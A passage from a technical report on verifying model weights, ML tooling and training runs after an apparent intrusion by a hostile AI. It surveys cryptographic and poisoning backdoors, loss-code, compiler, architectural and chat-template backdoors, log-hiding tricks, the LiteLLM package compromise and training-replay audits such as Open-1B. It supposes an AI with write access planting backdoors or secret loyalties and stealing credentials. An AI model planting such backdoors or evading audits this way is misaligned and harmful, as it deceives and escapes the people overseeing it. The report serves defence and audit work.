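1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a grid of m × n random numbers drawn from a bell curve. This produces a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes the grid.
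2. The later layers do not magnify or shrink differences too much. The mathematical term is bi-Lipschitz.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor makes the model give nearly equal outputs for distant inputs. Its key is a pattern of plus and minus ones. Adding the pattern to a picture changes every pixel but barely changes the model's output, even when the key holder scales the pattern up. The key holder could therefore create false matches in a system that compares the model's outputs to decide whether two pictures match.

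The construction relies on a balancing puzzle, in which each number in a list is given a plus or minus sign so that the total is as close to zero as possible. For the numbers 3.1, 1.9, 4.2 and 5.4, the pattern plus, minus, plus, minus gives exactly zero. With 10,000 random numbers, a vast number of patterns come close to zero, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the best ones. In the network, one pattern has to balance all m rows of the grid at once. Someone who chooses the pattern and the numbers together starts with an excellent solution, while everyone else has to search for one.

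Honest networks of this kind also contain such patterns, although nobody knows what they are. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find one in either an honest or a backdoored network by trying every possibility, so finding one would not show whether anybody had planted it. The weights of either network are almost equally likely to have come from the honest procedure or the backdooring one, and the backdoored network differs in that somebody knows a secret about it.

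The theorem bounds both how well the backdoor hides and how much it gives the key holder. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

distance ≤ √(m/n),

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

The strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means the key holder has an advantage. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences.

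For pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000. If the first layer reduces them to m = 100 numbers, the distance √(m/n) is 0.1, and the best possible test is right 55 per cent of the time. The strength is 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 10²⁷, divided by β. These figures are only illustrative because the theorem leaves out constants. One logarithmic factor in the full statement would alone raise the distance to 0.21 and the best test's success rate to 61 per cent. With a common setting of the network's activation function, β could reduce the strength by a factor of 10¹⁰ over five layers, which would still leave about 10¹⁷.

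The distance can't be much smaller than this, because Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test that comes close to the limit. The inspector adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. In the example, an honest grid gives a total of about 1,000,000. Forcing the rows to balance removes a little of their variation, so a backdoored grid gives about 999,900. But the total for an honest grid typically varies by about 1,400 in either direction, so the inspector would judge a grid correctly only about 51 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

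The theorem protects the attacker only when the first layer compresses the input heavily. In the paper's demonstration, the first layer of a network trained on small pictures of clothing reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. Since √(256/784) is 0.57, the theorem guarantees little at that size. The paper leaves the exact distance for practical sizes to later work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also planted stronger backdoors than the theorem covers. In a layer that reduced 100 numbers to 30, the planted pattern gave a result of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.13. At that strength, clean and backdoored networks are no longer statistically alike, so a test with enough computing power could tell them apart. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

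### Where the random numbers came from

In the 2026 construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer, and leaves the training data and weight updates alone. A company could therefore vet every document, replay every training step from the stored starting weights, reproduce the finished model bit for bit, and still have a backdoored model. Studying the starting weights wouldn't help because they look random, so the company has to know how they were generated.

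Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested three ways to prevent an outside trainer from tampering with the random numbers used in training. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one follows the protocol. They note that cryptographic proofs verifying a whole training run take considerably more computation than the training.

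If a company checking an old run recorded the seed, it has a simpler option. It can regenerate the starting weights from the seed, using a clean copy of the standard random-number generator, and compare them with the weights on file. If the AI substituted weights, the two sets will differ. But the AI might have changed the recorded seed as well. Changing the seed would probably not be enough for the 2026 construction, because the attacker has to choose the pattern and the numbers together, and a standard generator doesn't allow that. The attacker would have to find a balancing pattern for whatever numbers the generator produced, which is the hard problem again. An altered generator would be more dangerous, since it could return planted numbers for any seed.

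For a new run, people can choose the seed without any computer's influence, for example by rolling a die in front of witnesses. Fifty rolls give slightly more than 128 random bits.

### How much of this applies to language models

Developers train a language model's first layer along with the rest, so the 2026 theorem does not cover language models. Other researchers have tried to bring cryptographic backdoors to larger and more realistic networks. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classification and found that checking signatures required considerable extra computation. Choudhary et al. (2026) and Eggen et al. (2026) worked on modern image classifiers.

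Two results from 2024 concern language models directly. Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor from cryptographic functions in the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. No efficient method can trigger it without the key, even with access to all the weights, but an inspector might still notice that the model contains something odd. Kalavasis and colleagues hid a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. However, obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in this construction even models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits. An inspector who found such circuits in an ordinary language model would have good reason for suspicion.

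| Construction | Kind of model | What an inspector with all the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Find the machinery that checks signatures |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random numbers | Single-layer networks with random features | Nothing efficient |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Perhaps notice the backdoor, but not make it fire |
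| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models containing obfuscated circuits | Nothing efficient |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing, beyond a small error |

An attacker who can only poison training data is more limited. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attacks in which the secret rule that defines the trigger enters training only through the labels (the answers attached to the poisoned examples). Because the attacker's training run turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises them too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

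Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 whole numbers as inputs. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 to 93 per cent for the defender's models. Under a harder rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models scored about 50 per cent on new lists, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

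This is good news about outsiders who plant text on public websites, but it helps little after the kind of break-in considered here. The defender needs a collection of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and a company that doesn't know the trigger has no such collection. In Kaneko's tests, trigger inversion could often supply these inputs, but it had to start from the planted response. An AI with write access can also change the weights and the random numbers directly, not just the labels.

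None of these results shows that any language model in use today contains an undetectable backdoor, or that an attacker could hide a complex goal this way. The backdoors with white-box guarantees mostly change a classification or make two outputs nearly equal, whereas a model with a secret loyalty has to recognise opportunities and plan. But the constructions are recent, and a hostile AI with strong mathematical ability might have found one that researchers have not published.

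The proofs show that no scanner can certify weights as clean for every network, because for some networks honest and backdoored weights are practically indistinguishable. A security company's claim for its scanner is therefore credible only if the company specifies the kinds of network and backdoor the scanner covers.

### Catching a backdoor in use

A company that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first chooses a normal model that gives yes-or-no answers. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker makes a second model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the first on all except a small fraction ε of inputs.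 The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can check an input by training many new models, each on a modest sample of the suspect model's outputs for random inputs. He then runs the new models on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, each sample probably contains none of them, so the new models should give the normal output. If most of their outputs differ from the suspect model's, he rejects the input.

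How well this works depends on how flexible the type of model is. Mathematicians measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of error is, up to a constant factor, the VC dimension multiplied by ε. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.1 per cent. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

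Real defenders also have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every type of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For some types, such as decision trees, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series to single them out, so the defender only has to count the questions.

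But under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also proved that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can obfuscate the altered circuit. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every network. The proof leaves open whether an efficient defence could work for the networks that developers actually train.

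The voting method also has practical drawbacks for a language model. Every vote requires training another model, and the method assumes that the suspect model behaves normally on nearly all inputs. If the suspect model has a secret loyalty that slightly affects many of its answers, the new models could acquire it from those answers, as student models acquired traits from their teachers in the subliminal learning experiments.

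### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it. It compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers correctly for most inputs but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent. A user who wants 370 + 450, which might be one of the bad inputs, can work around them without finding out which they are. She picks a random number, say 213, and asks the program for 370 + 213, which is 583, and for 450 − 213, which is 237. Then she asks for 583 + 237 and gets 820. One round needs three correct answers, so it succeeds at least 61 per cent of the time. If she repeats it about 100 times with different random numbers and takes the most common result,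 she will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time or less.

The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended it to machine-learning models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. For these models, the defender can compute a safe answer to one input at a time. For another group of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Neither technique depends on how the attacker altered the suspect model, and both only require querying it. But the model must be accurate on average, and the correct answers must have the assumed structure.

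This defence is stronger than the voting method because it works even if the attacker chooses which input to attack, but it makes a much more restrictive assumption about the correct answers. Nobody has shown that good answers to ordinary requests, such as writing a program or summarising a report, are close to any function of this kind. A user can't split such a request into random pieces and recombine the results, as she can with a sum.

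An older defense adds random noise to each input to try to disrupt the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can work if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and adding more noise may make the model useless on normal inputs.

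## Machine-learning software and tools

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern a model's weights. The software that trains, converts and runs the model is ordinary code, which programmers can read, rebuild and compare with older copies. A company still has to check this software, because an intruder who changes it can corrupt a new model during training or make a sound one misbehave in use.

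| Tool | What a tampered version could do | Does the change show in the stored weights? | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset loader | Add, drop or reorder examples | Only as learned behaviour | Loader's source, record of batches |
| Training framework | Change what the model learns from each example | Only as learned behaviour | Framework's source, tests of its results |
| GPU kernels (small programs that do the arithmetic) | Return wrong results for chosen inputs | Only if the company trained with them | Source if published, otherwise older copies |
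| Model file and its bundled code | Run commands when someone opens the model | No | File format, bundled code |
| Converter or quantizer (which stores weights in fewer bits) | Write different weights or add operations | Yes, in the converted file | Repeat the conversion with a clean tool |
| Compiler | Add a hidden branch to the compiled model | No | Compiler's source, a second compilation |
| Serving engine | Add hidden instructions to users' requests | No | Engine's source and settings |
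| Package registry | Deliver software that differs from its published source | No | Compare the package with the source |

### Corrupting a model trained on clean data

A dataset loader, which passes stored examples to the model, can corrupt training without changing any of them. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists an earlier attack that planted backdoors by reordering clean data. That attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time on average, so it was much less reliable than poisoning the data.

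Loaders can also let an intruder in. SC Media reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset. They exploited a flaw in how the site processed dataset settings and a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset.

The training framework calculates the model's error, called the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that calculates the loss. For each batch of clean examples, their code made copies in memory, added a trigger and the attacker's chosen answer to them, and included the model's error on these copies in the loss. The stored dataset never changed. In one experiment, a model meant to count the faces in a photograph also learned to recognise particular people.

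Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that code inspection can find this attack. But the tests in three popular code collections they examined for PyTorch, a widely used framework, checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. A better test would compare the value with a simple independent calculation. For example, if a model gives the correct token a 25 per cent chance, the standard loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Testers should repeat the comparison on a nearly finished model, because the malicious code can stay inactive until the loss falls below a set level.

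A newer attack would pass that test. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it offline on private data. The attacker has hidden malicious code in the Python file that defines the model's layers. During training, this code looks for secrets such as passwords, generates a query for each one, and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. Once the company puts the model online, the attacker sends the queries. The attack's success rate was over 98 per cent, with success defined as recovering every character of a secret.

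The code keeps this extra training out of the company's logs by reporting

L = L_main + (L_hidden − c),

where c is the current value of L_hidden. The two terms in brackets cancel, so the reported loss looks normal. But the framework treats c as a fixed number when it calculates how to adjust the weights, so L_hidden still affects the adjustment.

Li and colleagues report that their attack evades code auditing, but a standard numerical test should still expose it. The tester changes one weight very slightly, measures how much the reported loss changes, and compares this with the rate of change that the framework calculated. The two agree in code without the attack. Under the attack they differ, because the reported loss always equals L_main while the framework's figure also includes the effect of L_hidden. The test has to use real training data, because L_hidden appears only after the code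 has found a secret, and it has to include weights in the last layers, because the attack changes only those.

### Model files that can run code

Developers used to share many models as files in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The instructions can call any function, including one that runs commands on the computer, so opening an untrusted pickle file is as risky as running an untrusted program. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the security company JFrog found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites in 2024.

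The safetensors format removes this danger because its files contain no instructions to run. A safetensors file lists the arrays in the model, with their names and sizes, followed by the numbers in them. A company with old pickle files can convert them, but should do so on an isolated computer, because the conversion program has to open them first. Conversion doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, since it copies the same numbers into the new file.

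A safe weight file may also come with unsafe code. Software needs a description of how the model's layers fit together, and many developers supply this as Python code that runs when a user loads the model. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to allow such code to run. They also cite a count of over 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms, none of which isolates the code from the rest of the user's computer.

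Other formats store the model's computation graph, which lists its operations and how they connect. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites research showing that the graph in a TensorFlow SavedModel file can include operations that run commands. A graph can also contain a backdoor.

### Backdoors in a model's architecture

An architectural backdoor is an extra branch in the computation graph that detects a trigger and overrides the model's answer. Because the branch is part of the model's structure, replacing the weights doesn't remove it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean pictures. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2 per cent of the time.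 A company that retrains from scratch could therefore reintroduce a backdoor by reusing the old code that defines the model.

The most direct way to find such a branch is to compare the graph with the intended design. If the design has 32 identical layers and the exported file has an additional path from the input to the output, a program can list the extra operations. Reading the graph by eye is less reliable: in Langford and colleagues' user study, only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. Automatic comparison needs a copy of the design that the attacker couldn't change. It is also harder when the attacker spreads the trigger detector over several layers so that each piece looks ordinary.

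It is unclear whether anyone has used architectural backdoors outside research. Protect AI, a security company, scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, some of which it labelled architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call these cases "confirmed" in one passage and suspicious in another. The second description is better supported, because they know of no public analysis in which anyone activated one of the suspected backdoor branches.

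### Compilers

A machine-learning compiler turns a computation graph into a fast program for a specific kind of processor. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger detector to every model it compiled. For text, the trigger was a pattern of gaps between uses of the word "and". A model that normally flagged violent threats classified them as harmless when the text contained this pattern. The pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so testers would be unlikely to meet it by chance. The training data, weights and original architecture were clean, but the backdoor always worked and had no effect on other inputs.

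The backdoor left traces in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues translated a compiled language model back into readable code, they found about 600 additional lines in a function of 12,000. They thought investigators would generally miss these lines unless they already knew about the attack. They also expected automatic code scanners to miss the change in the compiler's source, because it contains no ordinary programming error. They concluded that somebody would have to read the source line by line.

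A company with a copy of the compiler from before the intrusion can compile the same model with both versions and compare the results, much as Reproducible Builds' users compare a program with its source. It can check a quantizer in the same way. The comparison requires the tool to give the same output every time, and it doesn't help with a model that someone else compiled and supplied without the original. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify.

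Even an unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor in a model. Compilers reorder a model's calculations to make it faster, which changes how the results round. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested three unmodified compilers and found that none reproduced a model's outputs exactly, although the differences were less than a millionth. They then built backdoored models that amplified these differences. The trigger had no effect until the models were compiled, after which it worked every time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the models before compilation.

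Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, extended this to seven language models with one to eight billion weights. They found the layer where the fast and slow versions of a model differed most consistently and edited a few of its weights to turn the difference into a clear internal signal. They then trained the later layers to misbehave only when both this signal and a trigger word were present. The attack worked between 61.7 and 95.4 per cent of the time on average, depending on how they sped up the model. The best of three simple defences reduced this to at most 2 per cent.

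Here the tampering is in the weights, so verifying the compiler would not reveal it. The company should run its backdoor tests on the model exactly as it will be deployed, with the same compiler and settings. The backdoor is no longer hidden in that form, but the tests still have to find the trigger word.

### Sound weights on a tampered server

Before each request, a short program called a chat template combines the developer's instructions and the user's messages into the single text that a language model reads, with markers to show who wrote what. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the models' weights. If a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the extra lines inserted a hidden instruction, for example to give a subtly wrong answer. Accuracy on factual questions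 fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent on average when the trigger was present and did not fall measurably when it was absent.

Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when several of the altered models were uploaded. The models were in GGUF, a popular format that stores the template and weights in one file. A hash of the whole file would therefore reveal a change to the template, but a hash of the weights alone would not.

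The template is readable text, so a company can compare it line by line with the version the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues object that this would cause too many false alarms on a public platform, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. The objection matters less to a company that only has to compare its own templates with its own old copies. It may even be practical to read every template on Hugging Face, where Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about three months.

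### The LiteLLM compromise

Programmers usually download some of their tools as packages from registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and each package may install others automatically. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use models from many companies. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched the user's computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that LiteLLM did not own.

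A bug in the malware helped expose it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious file ran whenever Python started, and then started Python again. The copies multiplied until they crashed a FutureSearch computer, where another tool had installed LiteLLM automatically. FutureSearch found that version 1.82.8 had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub, which suggested somebody had uploaded it directly to PyPI. It reported the package, and later that day found that version 1.82.7 was malicious too.

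LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the compromised packages after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the block at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM nevertheless warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00. Users of its official Docker container image were not affected because the image specified exact package versions. LiteLLM suspects that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software.

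To check whether earlier versions were safe, LiteLLM compared 20 PyPI packages and 20 Docker images with the source code for each release and recorded their hashes. All of them matched. LiteLLM (2026) later added that an outside company, Veria Labs, had reviewed its last 20 versions.

The comparison is reliable only if the source code has not been tampered with. FutureSearch suspected that the attacker controlled the maintainer's accounts, because the owner's GitHub account had closed the public report of the attack. LiteLLM says it found no malicious code in the main source. Users can check this further because Git, the system that stores the code, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents and history. If an intruder had rewritten an old version, its hash would no longer match the hash in copies on other programmers' computers.

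The malware stole credentials and, as far as these accounts show, altered no models. But stolen cloud keys could let a thief write to a company's model storage, so a company that installed either version should also check any model files those keys could reach.

### How far a company can check its tools

Tools are the easiest of the three surviving assets to check. Most are open source, so thousands of people outside the company have copies from before the intrusion. If two copies of a program's source differ, a programmer can read the changed lines, whereas a comparison of weights gives billions of changed numbers. The company can also test tools against correct results. A loader should deliver exactly the documents in the dataset, and a multiplication has one right answer apart from rounding, but nobody can write down the right answer to every question a language model might receive.

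The first difficulty is size, since one person reading 200 lines an hour would need about two and a half years to read a framework of a million lines. To reduce the work, the company can start from a release that predates the intrusion and read only the changes made since. It can also write a small, slow program that runs the same model without a compiler or a large serving engine, and compare the two systems' results on a sample of real requests. The results should agree apart from small rounding differences. This would catch a tampered engine that often alters results, but if the company checks one request in a thousand, it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching an attack that the intruder uses once.

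Some important tools come without source code. NVIDIA, for example, supplies major mathematical libraries for its GPUs as binaries. A company using one of these libraries can compare it with an older copy or a hash from NVIDIA, and test its results against open-source code, but it has to trust NVIDIA about what the library contains. The processors raise the same problem, and Childress and colleagues note that software-level analysis can't detect malicious circuits in a chip.

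Code that a suspect model wrote is harder to verify. Comparing a program with its source code cannot reveal a flaw that the model wrote into the source. Old copies help only if they predate the model's contributions, which may have begun long before anyone noticed an intrusion. If the version history is reliable and records which changes the model made, the company can remove those changes or have people rewrite them. It should start with the code that loads data, calculates the loss and builds the text sent to the model, since small changes there can affect everything the model learns or does.

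## Replaying a training run to check a model

Programmers can check a compiled program by compiling its source again and comparing the new binary with the original. The nearest equivalent for a model is a training replay. An auditor reruns the training steps with the recorded data, code and random seed, then compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

A replay can show that an intrusion did not affect a model, even when a hash cannot. The company that had checkpoints from 1 May and 1 July, and dated the intrusion to 1 June, had to discard the July checkpoint although its hash matched. If it repeats the training from the May checkpoint on clean computers, using data and code from before the intrusion, and gets exactly the July weights, then nothing the AI did in June affected this model, and the company can keep it.

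By then the company has repeated two months of training, so it would have a clean model even if the weights had differed. The advantage of a replay is speed, because it can start from every saved checkpoint at once. Training has to run in order, since each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If the company had saved a checkpoint every day, 61 groups of machines could each replay one day and finish together. If each group's final weights match the next group's starting checkpoint, the company has verified the whole period. If one group gets different weights, the company goes back to the checkpoint that group started from and retrains from there.

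All this depends on an honest replay giving exactly the same weights, which ordinary training does not do.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Most training frameworks offer a deterministic mode that keeps the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, the same between runs on one machine. But Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024) ran the same training on three models of NVIDIA GPU, with the same seed and deterministic settings, and got three different sets of weights. GPU models differ in their number of computing units and the size of their memory caches, so they divide up the same sum differently.

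An auditor may not have the same hardware as the developer, and a company that distrusts its old machines may not want to use them. Both need bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe how Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of strangers' computers, achieved this for a language model. They had to remove every source of difference:

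| Source of difference | Why machines disagree | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | Each kind of processor adds in a different order | Always add in one fixed order |
| Multiplying and then adding | Some processors round once and others twice | Always round twice |
| Numbers very close to zero | Apple's GPUs treat them as zero and others keep them | Always treat them as zero |
| Averages | Some processors divide and others multiply by the reciprocal | Always multiply by the reciprocal |
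| Random numbers | Each manufacturer's generator gives a different sequence | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
| Order of the data | It changes with the number of GPUs | Fix one sequence of text, then share it out |
| Combining results from many GPUs | The network software chooses the order | Fix the order in advance |

The second row shows how small the differences can be when they first arise. A calculator that keeps three significant digits computes 1.23 × 4.56 as 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088. Both methods are legitimate, and software that translates code for different chips chooses between them automatically.

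The order of the data needs a different rule. Open-1B's software arranges all the training text into one numbered sequence of short passages, using only the seed and a list of the files. It then assigns the passages to the GPUs in turn. Passage 30 goes to GPU 30 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 6 if there are 8, but it belongs to the same training step either way. An auditor with a single GPU processes all the passages for that step one after another and adds up the results in the order the cluster used.

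### From approximate to exact matches

Early methods required the replayed weights to match the originals only approximately. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a developer saves checkpoints and the order of the training examples, and a verifier repeats a few stretches of training between checkpoints. One purpose was to settle ownership disputes, since somebody who stole the finished weights would have no training history to show. The verifier accepts small differences to allow for hardware noise, and Srivastava and colleagues report that later researchers exploited this tolerance to forge histories. The method also assumes that an attacker wants to use less computation than training would take. This is reasonable for a thief, but an AI trying to plant a backdoor may use more.

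Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to verify which data a developer had used, even against an attacker with plenty of computing power. They found that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and weights W, they measured

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d.

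If the developer really used a document between two checkpoints, M should rise at the second one. A verifier can test this on a small sample of documents and repeat the training only for suspicious stretches. The checks can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses so much less computation than training is almost certain to miss a change to only a few examples. This makes the method unsuitable for finding a backdoor, which may need only a few hundred documents.

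Srivastava and colleagues obtained exact matches by having the developer calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. Occasionally, two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor copies the choice. With this method, all three kinds of GPU produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. The prototype took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

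A dishonest developer could pick from about a million (2²⁰) versions of the model by choosing 20 of these roundings itself. But all the versions would come from the declared data and differ only slightly, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way.

Exact matches also make disputes easy to settle. If the developer and auditor each keep a hash of the weights after every step, they can compare the hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, they can find the first step where the hashes differ in about 17 comparisons.

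Another approach accepts approximate matches but compares several trainers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who rents computing power from several cloud providers. The customer sends randomly chosen parts of the training to all of them and looks for a provider whose weights differ unusually from the others'. When half the providers each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6 per cent of the malicious ones. It assumes that malicious providers do not work together or plant the same backdoor. That is plausible for rival companies, but an AI that had stolen the customer's passwords for all the providers could plant the same one everywhere.

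Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show that the training was computed correctly without revealing the data or weights. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the machine that did the training, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a network with ten million weights. At that rate, 80,000 steps would take more than three years. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2025 system that takes less than a second per step for a network of the same size. That is much faster, but a small language model today has a hundred times as many weights.

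### Open-1B

Open-1B is the fullest attempt so far to let others replay a language model's training. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Gensyn published the training data, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. It also published a hash for each step, covering the batch of data, the weights, the calculated adjustments and the optimizer state (running averages of earlier adjustments, which influence the next one).

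To check a step, an auditor loads a checkpoint, runs Gensyn's replay program and compares the resulting hash with the published one. The program runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors. The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so to check a step in between, the auditor first has to replay the steps leading up to it. Saving a checkpoint at every step would have avoided this, but each one takes up about 16 gigabytes, at 10 bytes per weight, so the total would have been about 1,300 terabytes instead of 13.

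Replay also has to reproduce interruptions and corrections. Engineering problems stopped Gensyn's run several times, so it consists of seven segments. Each restart went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the engineers compared the new hashes with the old ones. The software also skipped ten steps after unusually large adjustments. Since it followed a fixed rule, a replay skips the same steps. If an engineer had chosen which steps to skip, an auditor would need a record of each choice.

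Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as well-optimised training in PyTorch. Their measurements suggest this estimate is low. The reproducible version was 6.8 times slower on one machine with eight GPUs and 5.2 times slower on six machines, partly because a slow network slowed PyTorch more than the reproducible version. Neither figure includes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1,136,000. At that rate, a three-month training run would take more than a year and a half.

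Gensyn limited the slowdown by doing most of the multiplication with 8-bit whole numbers, which made its software about 1.8 times faster than with the usual 16-bit numbers. This also reduced the model's quality. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit version trained on the same data. Gensyn also could not afford as much training as other developers. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 61.5.

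These results are the developer's own, and the paper reports no outside audit. Gensyn describes RepOps, the library for reproducible arithmetic, as proprietary. The paper claims that the run ends in a single hash which "definitively proves" that Gensyn trained the model as declared, but the hash is evidence of that only once people have replayed the steps behind it.

### How many steps auditors have to check

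Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long it takes to replay a step, but their figures allow an estimate. In the test on one machine, each H100 processed about 5,260 tokens per second. An ordinary step has 4.7 million tokens, so one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay it and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A laptop would be much slower. Gensyn therefore hopes that many volunteers will check a few steps each.

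Suppose auditors replay a random 1 per cent of the steps, about 810. If an attacker altered one step, they have a 1 per cent chance of replaying it. If she altered k steps and the auditors check a share a of the run, the chance that they catch at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

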